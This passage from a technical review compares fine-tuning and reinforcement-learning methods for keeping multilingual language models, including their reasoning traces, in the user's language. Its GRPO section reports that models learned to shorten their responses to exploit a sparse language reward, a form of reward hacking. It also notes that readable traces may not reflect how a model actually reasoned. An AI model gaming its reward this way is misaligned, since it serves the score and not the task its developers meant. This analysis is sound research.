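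A developer who needs to train on answers from outside sources could mix in some of the model's own answers. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes sampling new answers from the model to prompts from earlier tasks and adding the good ones to the SFT data. When Qwen 2.5 7B learned a series of tasks by ordinary SFT, its performance on earlier tasks fell by 13.9 points. Replaying answers to 10% of the old prompts reduced the loss to 0.7 points, and replaying answers to 1% reduced it to 2.3 points. For language confusion, the old prompts could be English questions and maths problems.

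Training on the model's own outputs does not prevent forgetting if it goes too far. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports severe forgetting when researchers trained for the largest gain on a new task, both with ordinary SFT and with a version based on the model's own outputs. It recommends choosing among trained models by what they retain as well as what they gain. This advice fits language confusion well, because the last few tenths of a point in RPR may not be worth a further loss of accuracy.

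None of these experiments involved training a model to reduce language confusion, so they cannot show how much of the loss in the 16 SFT runs came from the Bactrian-X answers. But given their results, it is unsafe to conclude that SFT is inherently the most damaging method.

### Counting English as an error

With strict scoring, which counts English words as confusion, the order of the methods changes.

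| Method | RPR | Target-language word share | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.27% | 82.31% | 58.24% |
| SFT | 47.20% | 73.01% | 50.71% |
| DPO | 72.73% | 84.02% | 54.60% |
| ORPO | 69.75% | 86.51% | 54.61% |
| TLPO | 77.59% | 85.64% | 56.17% |

SFT made the models use more English. When they were asked to write maths solutions in the target language, the share of clean responses fell from 60.4% to 30.1%, and only 52% of the words were in the target language.

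Choo and colleagues conclude that enforcing strict language constraints through SFT can make training unstable, but their SFT models were probably never trained under such a constraint. Each of the ten SFT accuracy scores is the same under both scoring rules, so the researchers apparently scored the same models twice. The other methods' scores differ, which suggests that the researchers retrained those models with English marked as an error. They removed Bactrian-X prompts that contained foreign characters but mention no such filter for the answers, so the SFT models may have learned to use English from their training data.

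The RPR doesn't measure how many words in a failed response are wrong, and this share was much higher after DPO than after TLPO. On the benchmark's monolingual prompts, 16.5% of responses failed before training, and 0.35% of all words were outside the target language. If failed responses were of average length, about 2% of their words were wrong. After DPO, only 12.1% of responses failed, but 4.1% of all words were wrong, or about a third of each failed response. After TLPO, 3.6% of responses failed, with about 3% of their words wrong. A single failed run could have caused DPO's result, but the researchers break down only the English-neutral results by run.

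TLPO was good at removing stray English words but did little to reduce long English passages on two of the five tests. On cross-lingual prompts, the share of words in the target language rose only from 78.1% to 78.7%. On knowledge questions, it rose from 58.3% to 60.3% with TLPO and to 71.4% with ORPO.

DPO, ORPO and TLPO each lost 0.4 to 1.8 points more accuracy than under neutral scoring. Choo and colleagues attribute the losses to suppressing English, the main language in which these models store knowledge and reason. This explanation is plausible for the three methods they retrained, and it is a reason to permit English terms where users accept them.

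### Correcting only the first wrong token

TLPO trains only at the confusion point, where the 16 most probable tokens are the candidates, so it learns nothing from responses without confusion. The model writes three more tokens after each candidate before the detector checks the text, because some tokens hold only part of a character and the detector cannot identify the script until the character is complete.

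Each candidate t receives a reward R(t), which is higher if the text stays in the target language. The method converts these rewards into "advantages", which set the direction and size of the training push:

A(t) = p(t) (R(t) − μ) / Z

Here p(t) is the candidate's probability, μ is the probability-weighted average reward, and Z scales the advantages so that their absolute values add up to 1. The table shows an invented Korean example with four candidates, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and μ = 0.44.

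| Candidate | Probability | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian token | 40% | 0 | −0.400 |
| First Korean token | 30% | 1 | +0.375 |
| Second Korean token | 10% | 1 | +0.125 |
| Chinese token | 10% | 0 | −0.100 |

The positive advantages always add up to 0.5 and the negative ones to −0.5. The most likely wrong token gets the strongest downward push, and the most likely Korean token gets the strongest upward push.

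Training then maximises

J = average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − β KL

The ratio ρ is a candidate's current probability divided by its probability when the software made the list. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so a candidate stops contributing once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. The KL term penalises moving away from the original model at that position. In the main experiments, the researchers made two such updates for each batch of eight prompts.

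Because the advantages add up to zero, the first update directly changes only the scores of the listed candidates. Choo and colleagues tested this with eight candidates on 100 prompts where exactly three of the eight were wrong, and found that wrong-language tokens outside the list also became less likely. They suggest that tokens of one language depend on shared parts of the network, so lowering the scores of some also lowers the scores of the rest.

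TLPO needs at least one candidate in the right language, since otherwise all the rewards are equal and there is nothing to learn. Zhang and colleagues checked for such candidates in Qwen3 8B while developing the Language Confusion Gate. At confusion points in translations, the most probable token was in the wrong language 56.7% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99.3% of the time. When such a token is available, TLPO only has to make it more likely.

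The number of candidates affected accuracy much more than language adherence. With Llama in Korean, the RPR stayed at about 99% whatever the number. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points with four candidates, 2.6 with eight and 1.3 with twelve, but by less than one point with 16 or more. Sampling candidates by probability gave lower accuracy than taking the most probable ones, and leaving the probability out of the advantage formula also lowered accuracy. The researchers ran these tests on one of the 16 model-language combinations in the main comparison and report no similar search for DPO or ORPO, so the comparison may slightly favour TLPO.

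TLPO had the highest average RPR (99.19%) and accuracy (58.08%) in the full comparison. Without the failed Qwen3 run, however, its accuracy is almost the same as DPO's, at 57.41% against 57.37%. TLPO was more accurate in seven of the remaining 15 runs and DPO in eight. The results therefore do not show that training on whole responses usually damages accuracy more than training on one token.

TLPO still removed more confusion than DPO, especially in Gemma, where its RPR was 98.6% against 96.2% for DPO. Unlike DPO, it also had no failed run. Its worst result was for Llama in Arabic, where mean accuracy fell by 2.6 points and the score on maths problems with Arabic solutions fell from 74.9% to 65.2%. TLPO needs only one full response per prompt, compared with 16 for the preference pairs, and each run took about 6 to 10 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors.

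Research on phrases that language models overuse gives some support to training on single tokens. *Antislop* (2025) describes a method for suppressing these phrases that also changes probabilities only where the unwanted text begins. The method kept GSM8K and MMLU scores within 1 to 3% of the original, while DPO lowered them by 2 to 5%. Vocabulary variety stayed at 95 to 102% of the original level, compared with 74 to 92% after DPO. Software can find exactly where an overused phrase starts, as it can with language confusion.

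### Why GRPO shortened the responses

In the GRPO runs by Choo and colleagues, three of the four models learned to write less when clean responses earned +1 and confused ones −1. This reward strongly favours short responses: if, for example, one word in 2,000 is in the wrong language, a 200-word response is clean 90.5% of the time and earns 0.81 on average, while a 50-word response is clean 97.5% of the time and earns 0.95.

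A graded reward removes most of this incentive. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) used the share of words in the target language as the reward for GRPO, which they compared with their sparse-autoencoder penalty. In the example, that share averages 99.95% at either length. But removing one stray word raises the reward very little, because a 200-word response with one error still scores 99.5%.

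This may be one reason for their uneven results. They ran GRPO after SFT and measured how often responses contained text in an unwanted language. In Llama 3.1 8B, switches to Chinese fell from 1.16% to 0.52% of responses and switches to Russian from 0.67% to 0.30%. In Gemma 2 2B, switches to Chinese stayed at 0.74%, and in Gemma 2 9B, switches to Russian rose from 0.12% to 0.16%. A better reward for GRPO would probably need to count errors per word and separately penalise responses that are too short.

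### Why the ranking differs from the Korean study

In the 2025 experiment by Lee and colleagues, ORPO matched SFT on language adherence and DPO was far behind. In the 2026 comparison by Choo and colleagues, DPO beat ORPO, and SFT ranked either near the top or last, depending on how the researchers scored English. The choice of language does not explain why DPO and ORPO switched order, because DPO also beat ORPO in the Korean runs alone, where the English-neutral RPR was 99.1% after SFT, 98.5% after DPO and 95.8% after ORPO.

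| | Lee and colleagues | Choo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.7B and 7B, often confused at high temperatures | 4B to 8B, 96.7% of responses clean under neutral scoring |
| Answers for SFT | Translated, Korean text only | From Bactrian-X, with no reported filter for English |
| Chosen responses for DPO and ORPO | The same translated answers | The model's own clean responses |
| Rejected responses | English versions of the answers | The model's own confused responses |
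| Accuracy tests | One multiple-choice test in Korean | Ten scores, including mathematics and reasoning |

The source of the chosen responses most likely explains why ORPO's results differed. In the Korean study, ORPO and SFT used the same all-Korean answers and produced almost identical results. In the later study, ORPO used the model's own responses while SFT used Bactrian-X, and their results diverged. This is what one would expect if ORPO behaves mostly like SFT on the chosen responses.

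*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) also found similarities between ORPO and SFT, but on other qualities. The study trained an older 7B Llama model with several methods, all starting from the same SFT model. On unfamiliar prompts, DPO and a related method were the most factually accurate, SFT was the least, and ORPO shared several of SFT's weaknesses. A language model did most of the judging and agreed with human judges on factual accuracy 77.6% of the time.

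DPO probably benefited from the change in data, because the sampled pairs contained each model's own errors instead of answers entirely in English. DPO also did not have to make translated answers more likely.

SFT looked good in one study and bad in the other because the studies treated English differently. Lee and colleagues counted English as an error, but they had also removed every training answer that contained any, so their SFT models learned to write only Korean. The Bactrian-X models were not trained on data filtered this way, and they failed the strict test more often after training than before. Scoring cannot explain the order of DPO and ORPO, however, since DPO had the higher RPR under both scoring rules.

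The two studies' accuracy results also appear to conflict, but their tests differ in what they can detect. Lee and colleagues found no significant loss on Korean multiple-choice questions. Choo and colleagues would also have found no loss if they had used only ARC-Challenge, where the average stayed between 82.5% and 83.0% for every method. Even the failed Qwen3 models scored over 90% on it. Scores fell on tests that require longer reasoning or exact instruction-following, and the Korean study included neither kind.

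## When the reasoning itself must stay in the user's language

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, before they give a final answer. A user may want only the answer to be in the target language, or the trace as well.

A model can answer in the user's language without reasoning in it. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* tested five reasoning models in eight languages on PolyMath, a set of maths problems at four levels of difficulty. The models were instructed to reason and answer in the language of the question. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B Thinking never reasoned in Arabic at any level. Yet even on the hardest problems, at least 90% of its answers in each of the eight languages were in the requested language. That is enough for someone who reads only the answer, but not for a student who wants to follow the steps.

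### Why the language of the reasoning affects accuracy

Models are trained on far more reasoning in English and Chinese than in other languages. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe DeepSeek's open reasoning model, R1, whose base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English text. They suggest this may be why an early version mixed languages, and warn that R1 may reason and answer in English when the question is in another language.

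Weaker skill in a language matters more when the reasoning is long, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. Suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time in English and 97% of the time in Thai, and never corrects a mistake. It would solve a five-step problem 90% of the time in English and 86% in Thai. With 50 steps, the rates would be 36% and 22%.

### Forcing the language with a prompt

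Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, measured this cost in six open models from early 2025. They tested the models on MGSM, GPQA science questions and problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, all in 11 languages. Four of the models were distilled versions of R1, smaller models trained on R1's output.

An ordinary instruction, such as "Please always think in French", often failed. On AIME, the distilled 32B model reasoned in English 97% of the time when given French questions and told to think in French. When given Japanese questions and told to think in Japanese, it reasoned in Chinese 80% of the time.

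The researchers then wrote the first sentence of the trace themselves, "By request, I will start thinking in [requested language]", translated into that language. The model usually continued in the same language. The table shows the percentage of traces in the requested language ("matching") and the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | Matching, instruction only | Matching, with first sentence | Accuracy, instruction only | Accuracy, with first sentence |
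|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, AIME | 46.3 | 97.9 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| 32B, GPQA | 42.3 | 96.6 | 40.3 | 33.4 |
| 32B, MGSM | 94.0 | 98.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| 7B, AIME | 48.5 | 90.7 | 17.4 | 8.3 |
| 7B, GPQA | 44.4 | 88.1 | 25.5 | 19.2 |
| 7B, MGSM | 79.3 | 93.9 | 50.5 | 48.9 |

On AIME, the 32B model lost a third of its accuracy and the 7B model lost half. On MGSM's school problems, the 32B model lost no accuracy, but it had already reasoned in the requested language 94% of the time.

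These averages cover every combination of question language and reasoning language, including unlikely ones such as a French question with an instruction to reason in Telugu. When the two languages were the same, the 32B model already complied on AIME about two thirds of the time. The 46% figure therefore overstates how common the problem would be for most users.

The loss of accuracy can also be small when the task requires less reasoning. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same technique on a translated version of MMLU in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Across 14 languages other than English, it raised the share of the distilled 32B model's reasoning that was in the target language from 36% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.5%.

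Qwen3 14B's accuracy fell much more, from 68% to 57% on average, from 48% to 24% in Swahili and from 42% to 20% in Yoruba. But it also fell from 77% to 71% in English, where the model already reasoned in the right language, so the inserted sentence probably caused some of the loss, rather than the change of language.

### Fine-tuning on 100 or 250 translated traces

Qi and colleagues also tried SFT. They took maths problems from LIMO, a small collection with step-by-step solutions by the full-size R1, and had GPT-4o mini translate them into Japanese, Thai and Telugu. They then trained six versions of the distilled 7B model, each on 100 or 250 examples in one language. In the tests, they told each model to reason in the language of its training data.

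The next table gives matching followed by accuracy, both in percent, averaged over questions in all 11 languages.

| Reasoning language and test | Before training | 100 examples | 250 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, AIME | 41.5 / 14.6 | 76.4 / 4.9 | 65.0 / 9.0 |
| Japanese, GPQA | 29.2 / 27.4 | 61.6 / 12.1 | 46.8 / 9.3 |
| Japanese, MGSM | 58.6 / 50.7 | 64.8 / 46.4 | 77.9 / 42.9 |
| Thai, AIME | 29.1 / 18.6 | 99.6 / 4.6 | 91.9 / 8.0 |
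| Thai, GPQA | 25.6 / 27.5 | 98.0 / 9.1 | 82.3 / 11.6 |
| Thai, MGSM | 71.5 / 47.9 | 97.6 / 36.7 | 98.3 / 45.5 |
| Telugu, AIME | 15.8 / 24.3 | 99.6 / 0.2 | 100.0 / 0.8 |
| Telugu, GPQA | 5.4 / 33.5 | 99.2 / 3.0 | 99.8 / 1.6 |
| Telugu, MGSM | 94.6 / 31.7 | 99.6 / 5.5 | 99.9 / 7.8 |

A hundred examples were enough to make the model reason in Thai or Telugu almost every time. Accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons with the original model, and on AIME and GPQA it fell by at least 38% of its original value.

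Training on more examples sometimes lowered the matching rate, but mainly for combinations of problem language and reasoning language that few users would want. With 250 Japanese examples, the model reasoned in Japanese for 1.7% of the AIME problems written in Bengali, down from 29.4% before training. For problems written in Japanese, the rate rose from 73.3% to 98.9%.

The results are also better on easy problems when the question and the reasoning are in the same language. On MGSM, accuracy on Thai questions went from 50.0% to 47.2% with 100 examples and to 54.0% with 250. Accuracy on Japanese questions went from 50.0% to 51.6% with 100 examples and to 46.1% with 250. MGSM has 250 problems per language, so changes of this size could be chance.

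Telugu is different because the original model already reasoned in Telugu on every Telugu MGSM question, leaving no language errors for training to correct. Accuracy still fell from 24.4% to 10.8% after training on 100 examples, so the training itself must have caused the loss.

The GPQA scores also suggest a problem besides weaker reasoning. Guessing would score about 25%, but the Telugu models scored 3% or less, so they must often have given no answer that the scoring software could read. The software looked for an answer in a set format, and the researchers capped every response at about 16,400 tokens. Tokenizers often split Telugu into many small pieces, so long traces may have reached the limit before the answer.

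Poor translations may also have lowered accuracy. In one of the two Japanese training examples that Qi and colleagues reproduce, the solution begins with rules for a translator, such as keeping all mathematical expressions unchanged, which apparently came from the translation prompt. The experiment shows that a very small amount of SFT can change the reasoning language, but it probably overstates how much accuracy would fall with well-prepared data.

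### Rewarding the right language in reinforcement learning

The main alternative to SFT is reinforcement learning with a language-consistency reward. The model writes its own traces, so developers don't need translated ones. In the final stage of R1's training, the total reward was the sum of separate rewards for reasoning, general quality and language. The language reward was the share of words in the trace that were in the target language.

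Guo and colleagues report that this language reward slightly lowered performance. The finished R1 model still solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, an earlier version trained without the reward. R1 also had other training that R1-Zero lacked, so these two scores do not isolate the reward's effect.

The weight of the language reward determines how much accuracy the model can lose in training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a reasoning trace in Thai earns an extra w. If the model is right 60% of the time when it reasons in English and 30% of the time in Thai, its average reward is 0.6 in English and 0.3 + w in Thai, so training favours Thai only if w is above 0.3. Problems with a wider accuracy gap need a larger w.

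With no language reward, training favours whichever language gives more correct answers. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) describes this in a version of GRPO that initially encouraged the model to think in several languages. At first, the model used Chinese and Thai for Thai questions, and English and Chinese for Bengali ones. By the fifth pass through the data, it reasoned mostly in English, with occasional terms from the question's language.

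Later methods try to improve reasoning in the target language as well as penalising English. *Think Natively* (2025) uses a language reward that is 0 if both the trace and the answer are in the language of the question and −1 otherwise. A second reward compares the trace with the model's own English reasoning on the same problem, so the model can learn from what it already does well in English. The trained models used the right language almost every time.

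*LANG* (2026) gives the model hints in several languages during reinforcement learning. It starts from the trade-off between language consistency and accuracy that Qi and colleagues also found. On MMATH, a multilingual maths test, a prompting method raised the share of Qwen 2.5 3B's reasoning traces in the right language from 23.3% to 85.1%, but accuracy dropped by 11.3%. Training without a language constraint raised accuracy but made the language less consistent.

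With hints and a language reward together, the models used the right language nearly every time. Their joint score, which counts only correct answers with reasoning in the right language, was on average 24.1% higher on MMATH and 18.7% higher on PolyMath than after GRPO with a plain language reward. A language reward therefore works better when the model also gets help with the reasoning. Requiring the model to reason in the user's language may still lower accuracy, because the comparison was with another model under a language constraint, not with one free to reason in English.

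These methods differ from the GRPO runs by Choo and colleagues, which rewarded only language adherence and in which three of the four models learned to write less. A reward for correct answers favors responses that keep the steps the model needs.

### DPO and ORPO on reasoning traces

Very little published work uses DPO to keep reasoning traces in the user's language, and apparently none uses ORPO. *x1* (2026) applies DPO to traces, but with a different aim. For each problem, the chosen trace is in the language that worked better, and the rejected trace is in the one that worked worse. DPO improved the model's multilingual maths results beyond what earlier training had achieved. This shows that DPO can influence the choice of reasoning language, but this setup would favour English wherever English worked better.

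To favour the user's language instead, developers would need chosen traces that are correct and in that language. A model may produce few of these on hard problems. Long traces would also worsen DPO's credit assignment problem.

### The case for mixing languages

Some researchers regard mixed-language reasoning as useful and want to teach it. For *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected CORE, a set of 14,000 traces from 17 models in 23 languages. The models often translated part of the question into a language they handled better, or quoted it in the original while reasoning in another language. Multilingual people similarly switch to the language they know best. The models reasoned mainly in English for most questions, but often mainly in Chinese for questions in Arabic, Hindi and Thai.

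In a statistical analysis that controlled for differences between models, languages and questions, reasoning traces were more likely to lead to correct answers when they used accurate words where the language switched, and less likely when the switching was irregular and unpredictable. How natural the mixture sounded made no significant difference.

Lin and Jurgens then fine-tuned three models in seven languages on six different tasks, with a million tokens of data for each combination. Two of the tasks taught only translation into English, with no reasoning. The other four used reasoning traces:

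- entirely in the user's language
- entirely in English
- in a mixture that a larger model had produced by itself
- in English, with randomly chosen steps replaced by translations.

Across about 80,000 responses from the original and fine-tuned models, those with reasoning mainly in English had nearly twice the odds of being correct as those with reasoning mainly in the question's language. For example, if 50% of the responses with reasoning in the question's language were correct, about 66% of those with reasoning in English would be. Responses with a more even balance of languages were also more likely to be correct, but those that switched languages frequently were more likely to be wrong. The evidence is therefore stronger for using English for much of the reasoning than for mixing languages as such.

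Training models on examples of language mixing had little effect on how they switched languages, whichever of the four kinds of trace was used. Training on general translation had a larger effect. The models chose words more accurately at the switches and reasoned in English more often. Accuracy rose by 2.26 points in Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba. This change was 4.20 points higher than in Hindi, Indonesian and Malay, which implies that accuracy fell by about two points in those three languages.

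Traces in the user's language had only a weak effect in Lin and Jurgens's study, while 100 examples changed the reasoning language almost completely in the experiment by Qi and colleagues. The results may differ because Qi and colleagues also told their models which language to think in and measured the reasoning language directly, whereas Lin and Jurgens studied mixing that arose without such an instruction.

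### Readable reasoning and the language of the answer

A trace has purposes besides accuracy. Qi and colleagues argue that users can check a model's reasoning only if they can read it, and that a correct answer with an unreadable explanation may reduce their trust. For example, a Thai teacher could use a Thai trace to find the step where a solution went wrong. However, Qi and colleagues did not ask users what they wanted, and acknowledge that a readable trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

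Zhao and colleagues examined that second problem by cutting traces short or inserting errors, then checking whether the answers changed. Models depended on their traces more in other languages than in English, which makes those traces more informative. But larger models depended on them less, so a readable trace from a large model may reveal less about how the model reached its answer.

A natural compromise is to let the model reason in any language and require only the answer in the user's language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* tested this with two small models, the distilled R1 7B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning. On the hardest problems, the distilled model still answered in the requested language less than 90% of the time for six of the eight languages, the same number as when it had to reason in the target language. For Phi, the number of languages below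 90% rose from six to seven.

Difficulty greatly affected both the reasoning trace and the answer. The next table shows the distilled 7B model's results on the two easiest levels of PolyMath when the prompt required the target language throughout.

| Language and level | Accuracy | Traces in target language | Answers in target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali, low | 47.5% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Bengali, medium | 50.9% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
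| Swahili, low | 4.5% | 89.9% | 85.3% |
| Swahili, medium | 35.7% | 1.9% | 1.6% |

On the harder problems, the model almost completely stopped using Bengali and Swahili. Its accuracy rose, most likely because it had switched to a language it reasons better in. Judged on accuracy alone, this would count as an improvement, although hardly any answers were in the language the user had requested.

A model can reason in English and still answer in the user's language, as Qwen3 30B Thinking did at every level. The three models in the study that do not write a separate trace also showed no sudden collapse. But allowing the smaller reasoning models to reason in English was not enough to keep their answers in the user's language, so developers would have to train or check for that separately.
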